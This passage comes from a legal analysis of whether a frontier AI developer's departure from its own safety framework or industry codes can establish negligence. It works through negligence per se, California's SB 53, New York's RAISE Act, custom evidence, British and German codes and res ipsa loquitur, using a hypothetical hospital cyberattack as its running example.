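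Once a claimant satisfies both conditions, jurors decide only whether the defendant violated the statute and whether the violation caused the harm, not what a prudent person would have done. Under Pennsylvania's model instructions, jurors who find a violation "must find" the defendant negligent, whereas they only weigh the breach of a private standard with the other evidence. The claimant must still prove causation, so even if a statute required testing, the hospital would have to argue about what the skipped test would have revealed.

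Section 15 recognises five excuses. A violation is not negligent if it was reasonable given the person's childhood, disability or physical incapacity, or if the person took reasonable care in trying to comply. It is also excused if the person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply, or was misled by the confusing way the authorities presented the requirements to the public. The last excuse applies if compliance would have been more dangerous than the violation. A developer might need this excuse if a statute required a month of testing before any release and the developer discovered that criminals were using its current model to attack hospitals. Immediately replacing that model with a safer but untested version would break the law, but a court might well excuse it.

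The commentary on section 15 rejects several other excuses, including ignorance of the law, a reasonable belief that the statute is unwise, and a general custom of ignoring it. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its competitors also skipped the test, and probably not by showing that it had deliberately chosen a better one. Kritchevsky thinks the list of accepted excuses is too rigid, and notes that it does not seem to cover a driver who speeds to get an injured friend to hospital.

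Obeying a law has much less effect than breaking it. Under section 16, compliance is evidence of care but does not prevent a finding of negligence. A driver who obeys the speed limit on an icy road may still be careless, because the legislature set the limit for ordinary conditions. The commentary adds that lawmakers may have paid too little attention to potential victims. A judge can rule that a compliant defendant was careful if nothing about the case is unusual, but defendants cannot count on this. A developer that kept every promise in its framework could likewise be negligent if a prudent developer would have done more.

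### Three approaches among the states

Not every state gives a statutory violation the force that section 14 describes. Kritchevsky reports a sixteen-year-old count from the Restatement's notes that divides the states into three groups. The table applies each group's approach to a developer that skipped a test required by statute.

| Effect of the violation | States in the 2010 count | The developer offers no explanation | The developer proves that it ran a different, equally good test |
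|---|---|---|---|
| Breach established | A "strong majority" | The jury must find breach | Irrelevant, unless a recognised excuse applies |
| Breach presumed | Four | The law presumes breach | May rebut the presumption, depending on the state's rule |
| Evidence only | About a dozen | The jury decides | The jury weighs the violation against the substitute |

The presumption is the closest existing model for the proposed rule, and California has codified it. Public.law's *Evidence Code section 669* sets out four conditions. The defendant must have violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity, and the violation must have proximately caused death or injury to a person or property. The injury must have resulted from the kind of occurrence the law was meant to prevent, and the victim must belong to the class it was meant to protect. If all four hold, the court presumes that the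 defendant failed to take due care. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 669* (1967) places the section among the presumptions affecting the burden of proof, so if the section applied to a developer, the developer would have to prove that it was not negligent. Adding safety codes to the list of statutes, ordinances and regulations would produce something very like the proposed rule.

That drafter would also have to change the standard for rebutting the presumption. An adult defendant in California must prove that they did what one could reasonably expect of a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law". A developer that replaced a required test with one it preferred was not trying to comply, so it would not meet this standard, however good the substitute was. The proposed rule lets a developer rebut the presumption by showing that it took reasonable care, whether or not it tried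 to keep its promise.

Minnesota's older rule was more forgiving, because state law made a violation only prima facie evidence of negligence. In *Howard v. Marchildon* (1949), a driver turning left signalled by opening the car door, as local drivers did in winter, although the statute required an arm out of the window. The custom could count in the driver's favour, and the state's supreme court upheld the finding that the driver had not been negligent. Arizona's supreme court has observed that the same evidence of custom would be irrelevant where a violation is negligence per se. A presumption that borrowed California's wording would require developers to follow their codes exactly, while one that followed Minnesota would let them prove that a substitute precaution worked.

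In California, the jury usually decides whether a violation occurred. If the defendant admits the violation or nobody disputes it, the judge can tell the jury that it is established, according to the model jury instruction *CACI No. 419. Presumption of Negligence per se (Causation Only at Issue)* (Justia, 2003). Under a similar rule for safety codes, a developer that publicly reported missing a promised test would have supplied much of the proof that it violated the code.

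### The argument for extending the doctrine to safety codes

If breaking a safety statute can prove carelessness, perhaps breaking a safety code should too. The argument has three premises: a code's standard is as definite as a statute's, its drafters have the authority to set that standard, and courts benefit from deferring to it.

Some clauses are definite enough. Courts also require statutes to be definite, and Bexis, a contributor to the Drug and Device Law blog, has collected the rulings. In 2014 the Arizona Supreme Court confirmed that a statute stating only a general standard of care does not support negligence per se, and in 2011 a California appeals court required proof of "a specific statutory or regulatory violation". OpenAI's promise to test covered models before deployment would meet this requirement, but its promise to hold a model back until the risks are sufficiently minimised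 would not. Courts are not always so strict. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a negligence per se instruction based on a rule that drivers give "full time and attention" to driving. The first premise therefore holds for some clauses, and courts could use their existing test to disregard the rest.

The main objection is to the second premise, because no legislature adopted the code. In *Jorgensen v. Horton* (1973), a claimant argued that breaking the safety code of the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, was negligence per se. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed. It explained that the doctrine exists to stop juries from approving conduct that a legislature has called unreasonable, and that this reasoning does not apply to private codes. A Delaware court reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about the standards of a pharmacists' association.

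History gives some support to those who would extend negligence per se to voluntary codes. The first American case to use the term, *Simpson v. Hand* (1841), concerned a ship anchored at night without the customary lights, which the court acknowledged no positive law required. In the 1890s North Carolina's courts held railways negligent per se for not fitting automatic couplers before any law made them compulsory. Kritchevsky found no decision or commentary that explains why courts later confined the doctrine to violations of law, and suspects that legal treatises contributed by using the term only when they discussed statutes. The restriction may therefore be partly accidental. However, Kritchevsky proposes treating statutory violations as ordinary evidence of negligence, as violations of custom are now, which would not change the legal effect of violating a safety code.

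Codes that a legislature has incorporated into law seem to offer a better reply. In *Lutz Industries v. Dixie Home Stores* (1955), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that violating the National Electrical Code, which a private organisation wrote, was negligence per se. The state's building code required compliance with it, and the legislature had ratified the building code in 1941. In 1958 the same court decided *Sloan v. Carolina Power & Light*, about a telephone lineman electrocuted when a telephone line touched a power line. The claimant relied on the National Electrical Safety Code, a separate code issued by the US Department of Commerce. The legislature had never approved it, so the court would not let the jury see it. Courts today would usually admit the second code as evidence, but would still not treat violating it as negligence per se.

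These cases support giving full force to a privately written safety code, but only after a legislature has adopted it. Kritchevsky doubts that even adoption is enough, because legislators who approve a bundle of technical standards seldom mean to change negligence law.

Expertise might be another source of authority. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned in *Rudes v. Gottschalk* (1959) that a legislature can usually set standards better than a court because of how it is organised and how it investigates. Clarence Morris, a leading scholar of the doctrine, made a similar argument for safety regulations, because administrators with specialist knowledge write them. Kritchevsky points out that if courts defer because of expertise, they have more reason to defer to technical standards than to ordinary statutes. The staff who write a frontier developer's framework almost certainly know more about dangerous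 capabilities than California's legislators do.

Morris made an exception, however, where there was special reason to doubt the soundness or impartiality of the rules. A company framework gives such a reason, because the company wrote the rules by which the court would judge it. In 1969 the Washington Supreme Court trusted a standard for metal ladders because a special committee with a broad membership had published it after thorough research. The EU Code is closer to that model than any company framework. But because a company will probably make its own rules lenient, breaking one may be stronger evidence of carelessness than breaking a rule that an outsider wrote. This inference is weaker when the company wrote an ambitious promise to impress customers or regulators.

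A simpler reply is that the developer wrote or signed the code it departed from, and legislative authority matters only when a court binds people to a rule they did not choose. I think this is the best of the three replies, but it does not establish negligence. Consent makes it fair to hold the company to its word, but negligence depends on whether its conduct was unreasonably dangerous, and a company can break a promise without endangering anyone. The authority problem would largely disappear if a legislature enacted the proposed presumption, because elected lawmakers would then have decided how much weight a departure should carry in court. The problem remains serious when a judge is asked to create the presumption without a statute.

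The third premise is that courts gain by deferring. The Restatement's commentary gives three reasons for deferring to statutes. First, it would be awkward for a court to approve conduct that the legislature has forbidden. Second, the legislature speaks for the community with more authority than a jury does. Third, fixed rules save expense and prevent inconsistent verdicts when the same conduct keeps recurring. Only the last reason carries over to safety codes, because the question of what a developer should have tested recurs with every new model.

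American judges have had little success with fixed rules for recurring conduct. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a driver who could not be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look, and argued that courts should settle such standards "once for all". Seven years later, Justice Benjamin Cardozo rejected that rule because precautions that suit an ordinary railway crossing may not suit an unusual one. Frontier models vary far more than railway crossings, and a company may rewrite its safety code several times in a year, so it would be a mistake for courts to treat the code as conclusive. A rebuttable presumption is less risky because the developer can explain why the promised precaution did not fit the model.

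### When a statute orders a developer to follow its framework

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may give the hospital another route. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so departing from that framework violates the statute. In California, the hospital could try to use section 669 without asking the court to treat a private code as law. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on this argument and no scholar appears to have analyzed it, so the answer has to come from general doctrine and the wording of the statutes.

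A court would first need a specific standard of conduct, but the duty to comply with a framework leaves all the detail to the company's document. The hospital would argue that California has incorporated the framework, much as North Carolina incorporated the electrical code. The developer would reply that North Carolina's legislature had ratified an existing text, while California's accepted in advance whatever each company chose to write or later rewrite. The *Lutz* court had to distinguish a Kansas decision that struck down an electrical-code statute as too uncertain and as an unconstitutional delegation of power to a private group.

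The resulting standard would also differ from company to company. If two developers skipped the same cyberattack test and only one had promised to run it, only that one would have violated the statute. That fits poorly with a doctrine that replaces the jury's view of reasonable care with the legislature's. The Iowa Supreme Court has held that only a state legislative body, or an agency regulating statewide under its authority, can make rules whose violation is negligence per se. The hospital would answer that SB 53 does impose a uniform rule, because it requires every large developer to do what its framework promises.

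Membership of the protected class should be easier to prove. The legislature's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, refer to the need for "protection of the public". Some courts might object that a law protecting everyone gives no particular person a claim. The first Restatement, published in 1934, denied civil liability for breaking laws that secure only rights held as a member of the public. But the statute describes people whom a frontier model might kill or injure, and owners whose property it might damage, which is specific enough to include a hospital. The commentary on section 14 also notes that the question of class usually adds little to the question of purpose.

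The type of harm is a bigger problem. The framework that SB 53 requires deals with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The hospital lost $3 million, but the definition does cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and it includes intangible property, so the corrupted patient records would count as property. Under section 669, the nature of the occurrence also matters. The hospital could say that the legislature wanted to prevent autonomous cyberattacks, and that a small one has the same nature as a large one. The developer would say that the size of the disaster defines the risk, just as the danger of disease defined the rule about sheep. Both readings are plausible, but the developer's is closer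 to the statutory definition.

A developer could also argue that SB 53 is not a safety statute. In the findings, the legislature gives greater transparency as its aim and adds that safety will also depend partly on whether developers take due care. On this reading, the statute deals with disclosure and leaves safety to ordinary negligence law. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft partly supports this reading. It described the provision on shutting down models as "a disclosure requirement only", in contrast to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Singer and colleagues likewise describe the statute's aim as generating evidence for future policy.

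The hospital has a good reply, because under the commentary on section 14, preventing the accident need only be one of the statute's objectives. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, and the purpose of a framework is to manage and reduce catastrophic risk. The New York Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same finding about transparency and due care, so the dispute would probably arise in New York too.

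The attorney general's exclusive enforcement power is probably not a major obstacle to negligence per se. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides that only the attorney general can sue to recover the civil penalty, but this does not settle whether a victim may use the violation as proof in a different claim. In *Narramore* (1899), a federal appeals court held that violating a railway safety law was negligence per se even though the law provided only for criminal proceedings. It reasoned that the law would otherwise be little more than a dead letter. Later courts have regularly applied the doctrine to statutes that carry only public penalties.

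The National Law Review reads SB 53 as permitting no private right of action, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reads New York's law the same way. Such a right would let the hospital sue for the violation itself, even without proving negligence. The hospital does not need it, because it already has a negligence claim and wants to use the violation only to establish breach. Legislatures can expressly prevent that use. Kentucky and South Carolina, for example, provide that failing to wear a seat belt is not negligence per se. California's penalty section contains no such wording.

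Silence does not guarantee that a negligence per se claim will succeed, though. In *Wendland* (1981), the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to base negligence per se on federal workplace safety regulations, because instructing the jury that way would have changed the parties' common-law rights and duties, which the federal statute does not change. A court could read SB 53 the same way. Ezra Thayer, a Harvard professor who defended negligence per se in 1914, presumed that legislators know a penal statute will affect private claims. Kritchevsky would require some sign that the legislature meant to change the jury's role, and SB 53's findings contain none.

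The hospital's chances would be better if the departure led to a disaster on the scale that the statute describes. A court could then apply section 669 to a clear promise, such as one to test for cyberattack ability before release, without stretching the statute's purpose. For a $3 million loss, I expect a California court would let the jury hear about the departure but refuse the presumption. The proposed rule would therefore add most in cases with smaller losses, where section 669 is least likely to apply.

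New York may produce a different result once the RAISE Act is in force. Its courts treat the violation of a state statute as negligence per se, but the violation of an administrative regulation only as evidence of negligence. The Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If that office wrote a detailed testing rule, the rule would be a far more definite standard than a developer's own framework, but a victim suing over a violation of that rule alone would have only evidence of negligence to put before the jury.

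## Industry standards and company rules as evidence of negligence

A court that refuses to treat a safety code as law can still let the jury hear that the developer broke it. American judges have long admitted evidence that a defendant departed from trade custom and, more hesitantly, from technical standards that no legislature adopted or from its own staff manuals. The hospital can already use the developer's breach of the code as evidence of negligence, so the value of a presumption depends on how much it adds.

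### Custom

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. A radio forecast had helped persuade four other tows to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and a later forecast predicted worse weather. The two tugs had only their crews' own radio receivers, which did not work. Writing for a federal appeals court in *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld a ruling that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios.

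In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done no less than most of its competitors. Hand answered that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. That passage made the case famous, but Hand did not strictly need it. Whitney's abridgment of the opinion for an economics course includes a finding that there was no custom about radios, because some tugs carried them and others did not. Where some operators had thought a cheap and fairly reliable device necessary, Hand was willing to say that they were right and the others too slack.

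Some earlier courts treated following custom as conclusive proof of care, and others refused to admit evidence of it. Kritchevsky reports that neither rule survives. Under section 13 of the Third Restatement, following custom is evidence of care, and departing from it "in a way that increases risk" is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. The drafters found no state that takes a different view. They did not make custom decisive because a whole industry can be slow to adopt safety measures, particularly when its potential victims, like the hospital, have no contract with it and cannot bargain for better measures.

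Departing from custom is usually stronger evidence of negligence than following it is of reasonable care. Clarence Morris, whose article shaped the Restatement, reasoned that if a defendant used a more dangerous method than the rest of its trade, a safer one was evidently feasible, and a verdict against the defendant would not force everyone else to change. Morris also distinguished doing less than the trade from doing something different, since an unusual method may be an improvement. Under the Restatement's commentary, a defendant can reply that the custom is unwise, that the reasons for it did not apply, or that it dealt with the risk in another way. The hospital's developer would choose the last reply, because its safety chief says that two other evaluations covered the same risk.

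A jury may give evidence of custom great weight or ignore it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was hurt when a bathtub enclosure made of ordinary glass shattered, although landlords by then commonly installed safety glass. New York's highest court said that ignoring a customary practice "may serve to establish liability" if this was a proximate cause of the accident (Lumen Learning, *Use of Custom*). The tenant's evidence was enough to go to a jury. However, Morris was surprised to find no case in which a judge had directed a verdict for a claimant because the defendant fell below custom. In the table of five weights, a departure from custom therefore ranks as admissible evidence and sometimes supports a permissive inference.

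Medicine is the main exception, because in malpractice cases the practice of competent doctors defines the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, explain that this deference usually goes to licensed professions that discipline their own members, and that the computer scientists and engineers who build AI systems do not belong to such a profession. A developer therefore could not expect a court to defer to the practices of AI labs as it defers to those of surgeons.

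To rely on custom, the hospital would have to show that one exists. The Iowa Supreme Court has quoted the torts scholar Kenneth Abraham's observation that courts seem to expect at least a majority of the relevant companies to follow a practice. New York law requires only that the practice be fairly well defined within the same business. Publishing a safety framework would probably pass either test, since METR counts twelve developers that have done so. Testing for cyberattack ability before release is less certain to pass, because OpenAI promises it but version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed testing after release. If the hospital could not prove a custom, it could still use Hand's reasoning to argue that the developers who test before release are right. That argument would also work against developers who had never published a code, to whom the proposed presumption could not apply.

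Industry custom can also help a developer that has broken its own safety code. If a company promises more testing than any competitor and then cuts back to what the others do, the fact that it matches industry practice counts in its favour under section 13. Under the proposed rule, the court would presume negligence and the developer would offer its competitors' practice in rebuttal. The jury could still decide that all of them were careless.

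### Written standards

Some written codes record existing customs, and others recommend precautions that few companies take. For much of the twentieth century, most courts would not let juries see either kind. In *Mississippi Power & Light Co. v. Whitescarver* (1934), a federal appeals court excluded the National Electrical Safety Code, published by a federal bureau, because it contained only its compilers' opinions and could not be cross-examined. Five years later, Alabama's supreme court admitted the same code in *City of Dothan v. Hardy*, where a roofer had been electrocuted after brushing against wires that the city had strung close to a rooftop. The court agreed that the code had no legal force, but valued it as expert opinion published to protect the public. It also noted that excluding the code when it hurt a defendant would mean excluding it when it helped one. Kritchevsky points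 out that the courts were disagreeing about the rules of evidence, and that the reasons for exclusion had little to do with negligence.

The Restatement's commentary now treats a private standard or a government agency's recommendation like a custom if the evidence shows that the two are equivalent. It leaves admissibility to each state's rules of evidence. An expert normally has to explain the standard and why it applied.

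Failure to meet a voluntary standard can help a claimant get a negligence case to a jury. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (Wiggins, 2017), a foul ball fractured the skull of a visiting player standing in a five-foot gap in the dugout fence. A safety expert testified that ASTM, a standards organisation, had recommended since 2000 that fencing cover the whole opening of a below-ground dugout. A national school federation recommended at least 60 feet between the foul line and the dugout, and this dugout was 30 feet away. Neither recommendation was binding. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the player had enough evidence for a jury, though he had also presented testimony that foul balls had entered the dugout before and proposed several safer designs.

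The school nevertheless won a new trial, partly because the trial judge had excluded photographs of dugouts at nine other schools in the same athletic conference. The judge had compared showing them to a speeding driver pointing to other speeding cars. Wiggins rejected the comparison because a speed limit is law, and no law specified how the school had to build its dugout. So even if the hospital proved that the developer had ignored a shared code, the developer could usually introduce evidence that its competitors ignored it too. But Iowa courts do not admit evidence of a custom that covers a different kind of conduct, or one that is plainly careless, such as dumping spoiled molasses wherever it is convenient.

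Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technology and found that, for railways, cars, medical devices and digital platforms alike, complying with a standard was almost never conclusive and failing to comply was rarely enough by itself. Judges asked what the party wanted to prove with the standard, whether it applied to this defendant and this risk, whether it existed when the defendant acted, and whether a reliable expert was presenting it. The survey covers a fairly small set of published opinions, so it provides little evidence of how standards affect the much larger number of cases that settle.

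In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a recent case about driving software, the plaintiffs tried to stop Tesla from citing an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation. Tesla wanted to use the standard to show that its system requires constant driver supervision. The judge allowed this, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to give AI standards less weight than older ones. A custom is persuasive because it reflects what an industry has learned from accidents, and AI standards are appearing before there have been many accidents. This is a sound objection to treating the EU Code or the NIST framework as a measure of what prudent developers do. It has less force against a promise in a company's own framework. The hospital can use that promise to show that this developer had foreseen cyberattacks and thought a test for them worthwhile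 and feasible, even if the promise doesn't reflect the experience of the industry.

### A company's own rules

Courts are most divided over rules that a company writes for itself. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a passenger use a streetcar company's rules as proof of what care required, because doing so would leave the most careful companies worst off. Later courts have shared this concern, but some have still let juries consider the rules.

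New York's highest court held in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992) that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule asks for more than reasonable care. The court applied this in 2005 to the Metropolitan Opera, whose guidelines for ushers went beyond reasonable care.

Indiana limits what judges may tell jurors about a company's own rules. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the jury heard about the store's manuals. The judge told the jurors that breaking the manuals' rules tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its staff than it thinks the law requires, and because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do rather than on the company's opinion.

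Illinois has been more willing to admit such evidence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young football player lost a leg after a doctor put it in a plaster cast that cut off the circulation. The jury saw the hospital's own bylaws, the national standards for accrediting hospitals and the state's licensing regulations. The Illinois Supreme Court approved, reasoning that the documents, much like evidence of custom, helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but did not determine the standard of care.

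The Restatement's commentary would leave the choice between these approaches to the circumstances of each case. As Kritchevsky reports, it accepts that admitting a company's rules can be unfair if the company took more precautions than it needed to, but also that the rules may be relevant if the claimant relied on them when choosing to do business with the company.

California once had a presumption similar to the proposed one. In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), a police shooting case, the state's supreme court treated the police department's firearms manual as a regulation of a public entity, so breaking it raised the presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code. The legislature soon added section 669.1, under which a public body's manual raises the presumption only if the body has formally adopted it as a statute, ordinance or regulation. Lawyers can still offer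 other manuals as ordinary evidence. If California now enacted a presumption based on safety codes, legislators would have to justify giving a private company's framework more weight in court than a police department's unadopted firearms manual.

The best explanation is that a frontier developer's framework differs from a shop's manual. A manual instructs employees, and customers seldom see it. A developer publishes its framework for governments, customers and the public, partly to persuade them that they can safely let the developer continue its work. A company that gains trust by announcing a precaution has less reason to complain if a jury hears that it did not take that precaution. If the hospital never read the framework, it could not say that it relied on the promise, but the customer who built the agent perhaps could.

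Under New York's test, the hospital would also need an expert again, because a judge can't decide whether the promised cyberattack test went beyond reasonable care without knowing what reasonable care required. If the law presumed breach, the developer would have to show that its promise went beyond reasonable care.

### Codes with a defined effect in Britain and Germany

British statutes specify the effect in court of departing from certain codes, and German courts have developed rules on the legal effect of technical standards. Public control over the text of these codes and standards varies a good deal.

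| Code | Who writes it | Who approves it | Effect of failing to follow it | What rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Code (Britain) | The transport secretary, after consulting representative organisations | Parliament, in that either House can block a change within 40 days | Any party may rely on it as tending to establish or disprove liability | Any evidence that the conduct was reasonable |
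| Approved codes of practice on workplace safety (Britain) | Usually the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, but sometimes an outside body | The HSE, with a minister's consent | In a prosecution, the court takes the matter as proved | Showing that the accused met the legal duty in another way |
| DIN standards (Germany) | Committees of the German Institute for Standardization, a private association | No public authority has to | The judge may infer that the breach caused harm of the kind the standard guards against | Facts that make another cause a serious possibility |

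Section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 sets out the legal effect of breaching the Highway Code. In *Powell v. Phillips* (1972), decided under an earlier version of the rule, a car hit a woman who was walking in the road at night with her back to the traffic. The driver argued that she was partly to blame because she had ignored the code's advice to pedestrians. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and held that a breach of the code does not create a presumption of negligence that the person in breach must rebut. A government department writes the code, Parliament can veto changes to it, and learner drivers have to study it, yet breaching it has about the same force in a civil claim as departing from industry custom has in American law. Anyone who proposes a presumption for a code that a company wrote alone has to explain why that code should have more force than the Highway Code.

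Approved codes of practice are much closer to the proposed rule. They give practical guidance on duties that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and its regulations already impose. Suppose the HSE prosecutes an employer that ignored the approved code on Legionella, bacteria that spread through water systems. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not follow a relevant provision of the code, section 17 requires the court to treat the corresponding part of the offence as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer complied with the law in some other way. The employer can therefore control the bacteria by a different method, but has to prove that the method was good enough.

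Parliament put that burden on defendants in criminal court, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything, so a similar shift in a civil claim for compensation is hardly extreme. But section 17 applies only where Parliament has already imposed a duty and a public regulator has approved the code as a suitable way of performing it, and most AI codes do not meet these conditions. SB 53 meets something like the first condition because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but no public body approves the contents. The EU Code comes closer to meeting both. Section 17 also does not apply to civil proceedings, where an injured worker can cite an approved code as evidence of what a reasonable employer would do but still bears the burden of proof.

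A legislature could copy the British arrangement by attaching the presumption only to codes that a regulator had reviewed. That would largely answer the objection that private companies cannot make law, but it would exclude nearly all the frameworks developers have published. Alternatively, the legislature could treat a developer's signature as a substitute for official approval. This is easier to defend for a code the developer wrote than for one it joined under government pressure.

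German law gives the greatest effect to standards that no public authority has to approve. The Federal Court of Justice describes DIN standards as private technical rules that serve as recommendations, but it treats them as a good guide to what safety requires and rebuttably presumes that they reflect the recognised rules of the trade. In a 1991 dispute over building work, it accepted that breaching a DIN standard raises a rebuttable inference of causation if damage follows soon after and close by. Courts reason similarly about the accident-prevention regulations that Germany's statutory workplace insurers write and the federal labour ministry approves.

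The technique is called prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). A German judge, who sits without a jury in civil cases, may find a fact proved because events of that type typically happen in that way. The defendant can rebut this without proving the opposite, by establishing concrete facts that make an untypical course of events a serious possibility. The claimant must then prove the point in full. This resembles Thayer's "bursting bubble" theory of presumptions, but it helps claimants more in Germany than the same rule would in America, because a German claimant must ordinarily convince the judge to a degree of certainty well above 50 per cent.

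The German inference helps with causation, where the hospital's case is weakest and which the proposed presumption does not address. A court taking a similar approach might infer from the skipped cyberattack test and the later break-in that the test would have prevented the break-in. But prima facie proof rests on experience of what usually happens, for example when a builder digs beside a house without supporting the foundations. Nobody yet has comparable experience of laboratories skipping evaluations, and a developer could point to other untested models that caused no harm. A German court would probably conclude that there was no typical course of events to rely on.

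### Whether voluntary AI standards already have legal force

Kierans and colleagues argue that the United States does not need a new rule to give voluntary AI standards legal effect. They rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, which they read as holding companies to reasonable practice even where common practice falls short of it. They propose that the practices in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework count as reasonable, because NIST has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely. The framework's companion document on generative AI suggests that organisations devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for the resulting damage. Writing in 2025, they thought many laboratories were already in breach.

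This is partly right. A hospital's expert could cite the NIST documents, a jury could find them persuasive, and a developer that had publicly warned of catastrophe would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The paper makes this modest version of the point in its reply to the objection that voluntary standards are unenforceable, where it describes standards as evidence of reasonable practice that is not automatically binding.

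The stronger claim does not follow from the case. Hand decided that an industry's habits do not bind a court, but he did not decide that a committee's recommendations do. He judged the radios by their cost and how well they protected the tows, and his passage on the tugs did not rely on any published standard. If courts have the last word on reasonable care, as Hand insisted, NIST's recommendations do not bind them either.

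Section 13 is also a problem for the argument. Its commentary says that negligence per se does not apply to a mere recommendation from a government agency, and that such a recommendation has the weight of custom only if it is equivalent to a custom. Kierans and colleagues rely on evidence that many developers did not follow the advice about halting plans. If that is correct, the advice was not a custom, and the hospital would need expert testimony to persuade the jury of its merits. NIST itself tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs and resources. Kierans and colleagues reply that frontier developers' money and acknowledged risks justify applying nearly all of it. That is a fair argument to make to a jury, but the developer is entitled to contest it.

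They further suggest that companies committed themselves to NIST's standards through the voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023, but the wording of those commitments is weaker. The companies agreed to work towards sharing information on safety risks, and the NIST framework is mentioned as an example of a forum or mechanism through which they could develop and adopt shared standards. Agreeing to take part in such an effort does not commit a company to devise a halting plan, so a developer without one has not departed from the commitments in the sense that matters for the proposed rule.

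Even if a jury found that the missing plan was a breach, the hospital would still have to prove causation. If the developer had set a high threshold in its plan, such as the Critical level at which OpenAI must halt development, the plan might never have applied to a model capable of a $3 million attack on one hospital.

The American Law Institute may eventually provide an authoritative view. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that aims to set out principles, grounded in existing tort doctrine, for assigning responsibility for harm caused by AI systems. The project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan. Geistfeld explains in the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts have decided too few AI cases for the Institute to restate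 the law. The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, so the hospital's claim for its disabled scanners seems to fall within it.

The American Law Institute has taken no public position on whether breaking a safety code should count as evidence of negligence or raise a presumption of it. Its project was still at the preliminary draft stage in May 2026, when Geistfeld discussed the growing importance of transparency and industry best practices, according to Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026). The Institute scheduled a meeting of its advisers on a further draft for June 26, and it shows drafts only to members and participants. Ramakrishnan has argued that a model's criminal-seeming behaviour should be enough to get a case to a jury, but The ALI Adviser, which published the argument, warns that its articles do not necessarily represent the project's position.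 Any principles the Institute adopts will not bind courts, though judges with few precedents of their own may well follow them.

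## Res ipsa loquitur: inferring negligence from the harm itself

A victim who cannot point to a broken statute, custom or promise can sometimes rely on res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The doctrine lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone, without evidence of any particular careless act. If it covered the break-in, the hospital would not need to know that the developer had skipped a test, or even that the developer had a safety code.

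### The falling barrel and the modern tests

The doctrine comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case. A barrel fell from an upper window of a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool and knocked down a man walking past. Neither he nor his witnesses could explain why it fell, so the trial court rejected his claim for lack of evidence. The Court of Exchequer reversed. Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse, because a barrel could not roll out of one without some negligence. He said the dealer had to prove any facts inconsistent with negligence.

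Pollock's reasoning depended on what usually makes barrels fall and on the dealer's employees having charge of this one. American courts turned the second point into a requirement that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Lawyers often cite section 328D of the Second Restatement (1965) for this test, but the section is a little looser. It requires an event that does not ordinarily occur without negligence, and evidence that sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes, including the conduct of the victim and third parties. Showing exclusive control is the usual way to eliminate those other causes.

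Section 17 of the Third Restatement (2010) drops the control requirement and allows the inference when the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of a class of actors to which the defendant belongs. This also corrects a flaw in the older wording, because an accident that is very rare among careful people may still have an innocent cause more often than not if careful people greatly outnumber careless ones.

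In most states the doctrine gives the victim a permissive inference of negligence, which is enough to reach a jury. A minority of states treat it as a presumption. California Evidence Code section 646 makes the doctrine a presumption that shifts only the burden of production, and the jury may still infer negligence after the defendant offers evidence of care.

Unlike the proposed presumption, res ipsa loquitur also helps the plaintiff prove causation. The jury infers that some negligence caused the accident, so Byrne did not have to identify the careless act and then prove that avoiding it would have stopped the barrel from falling.

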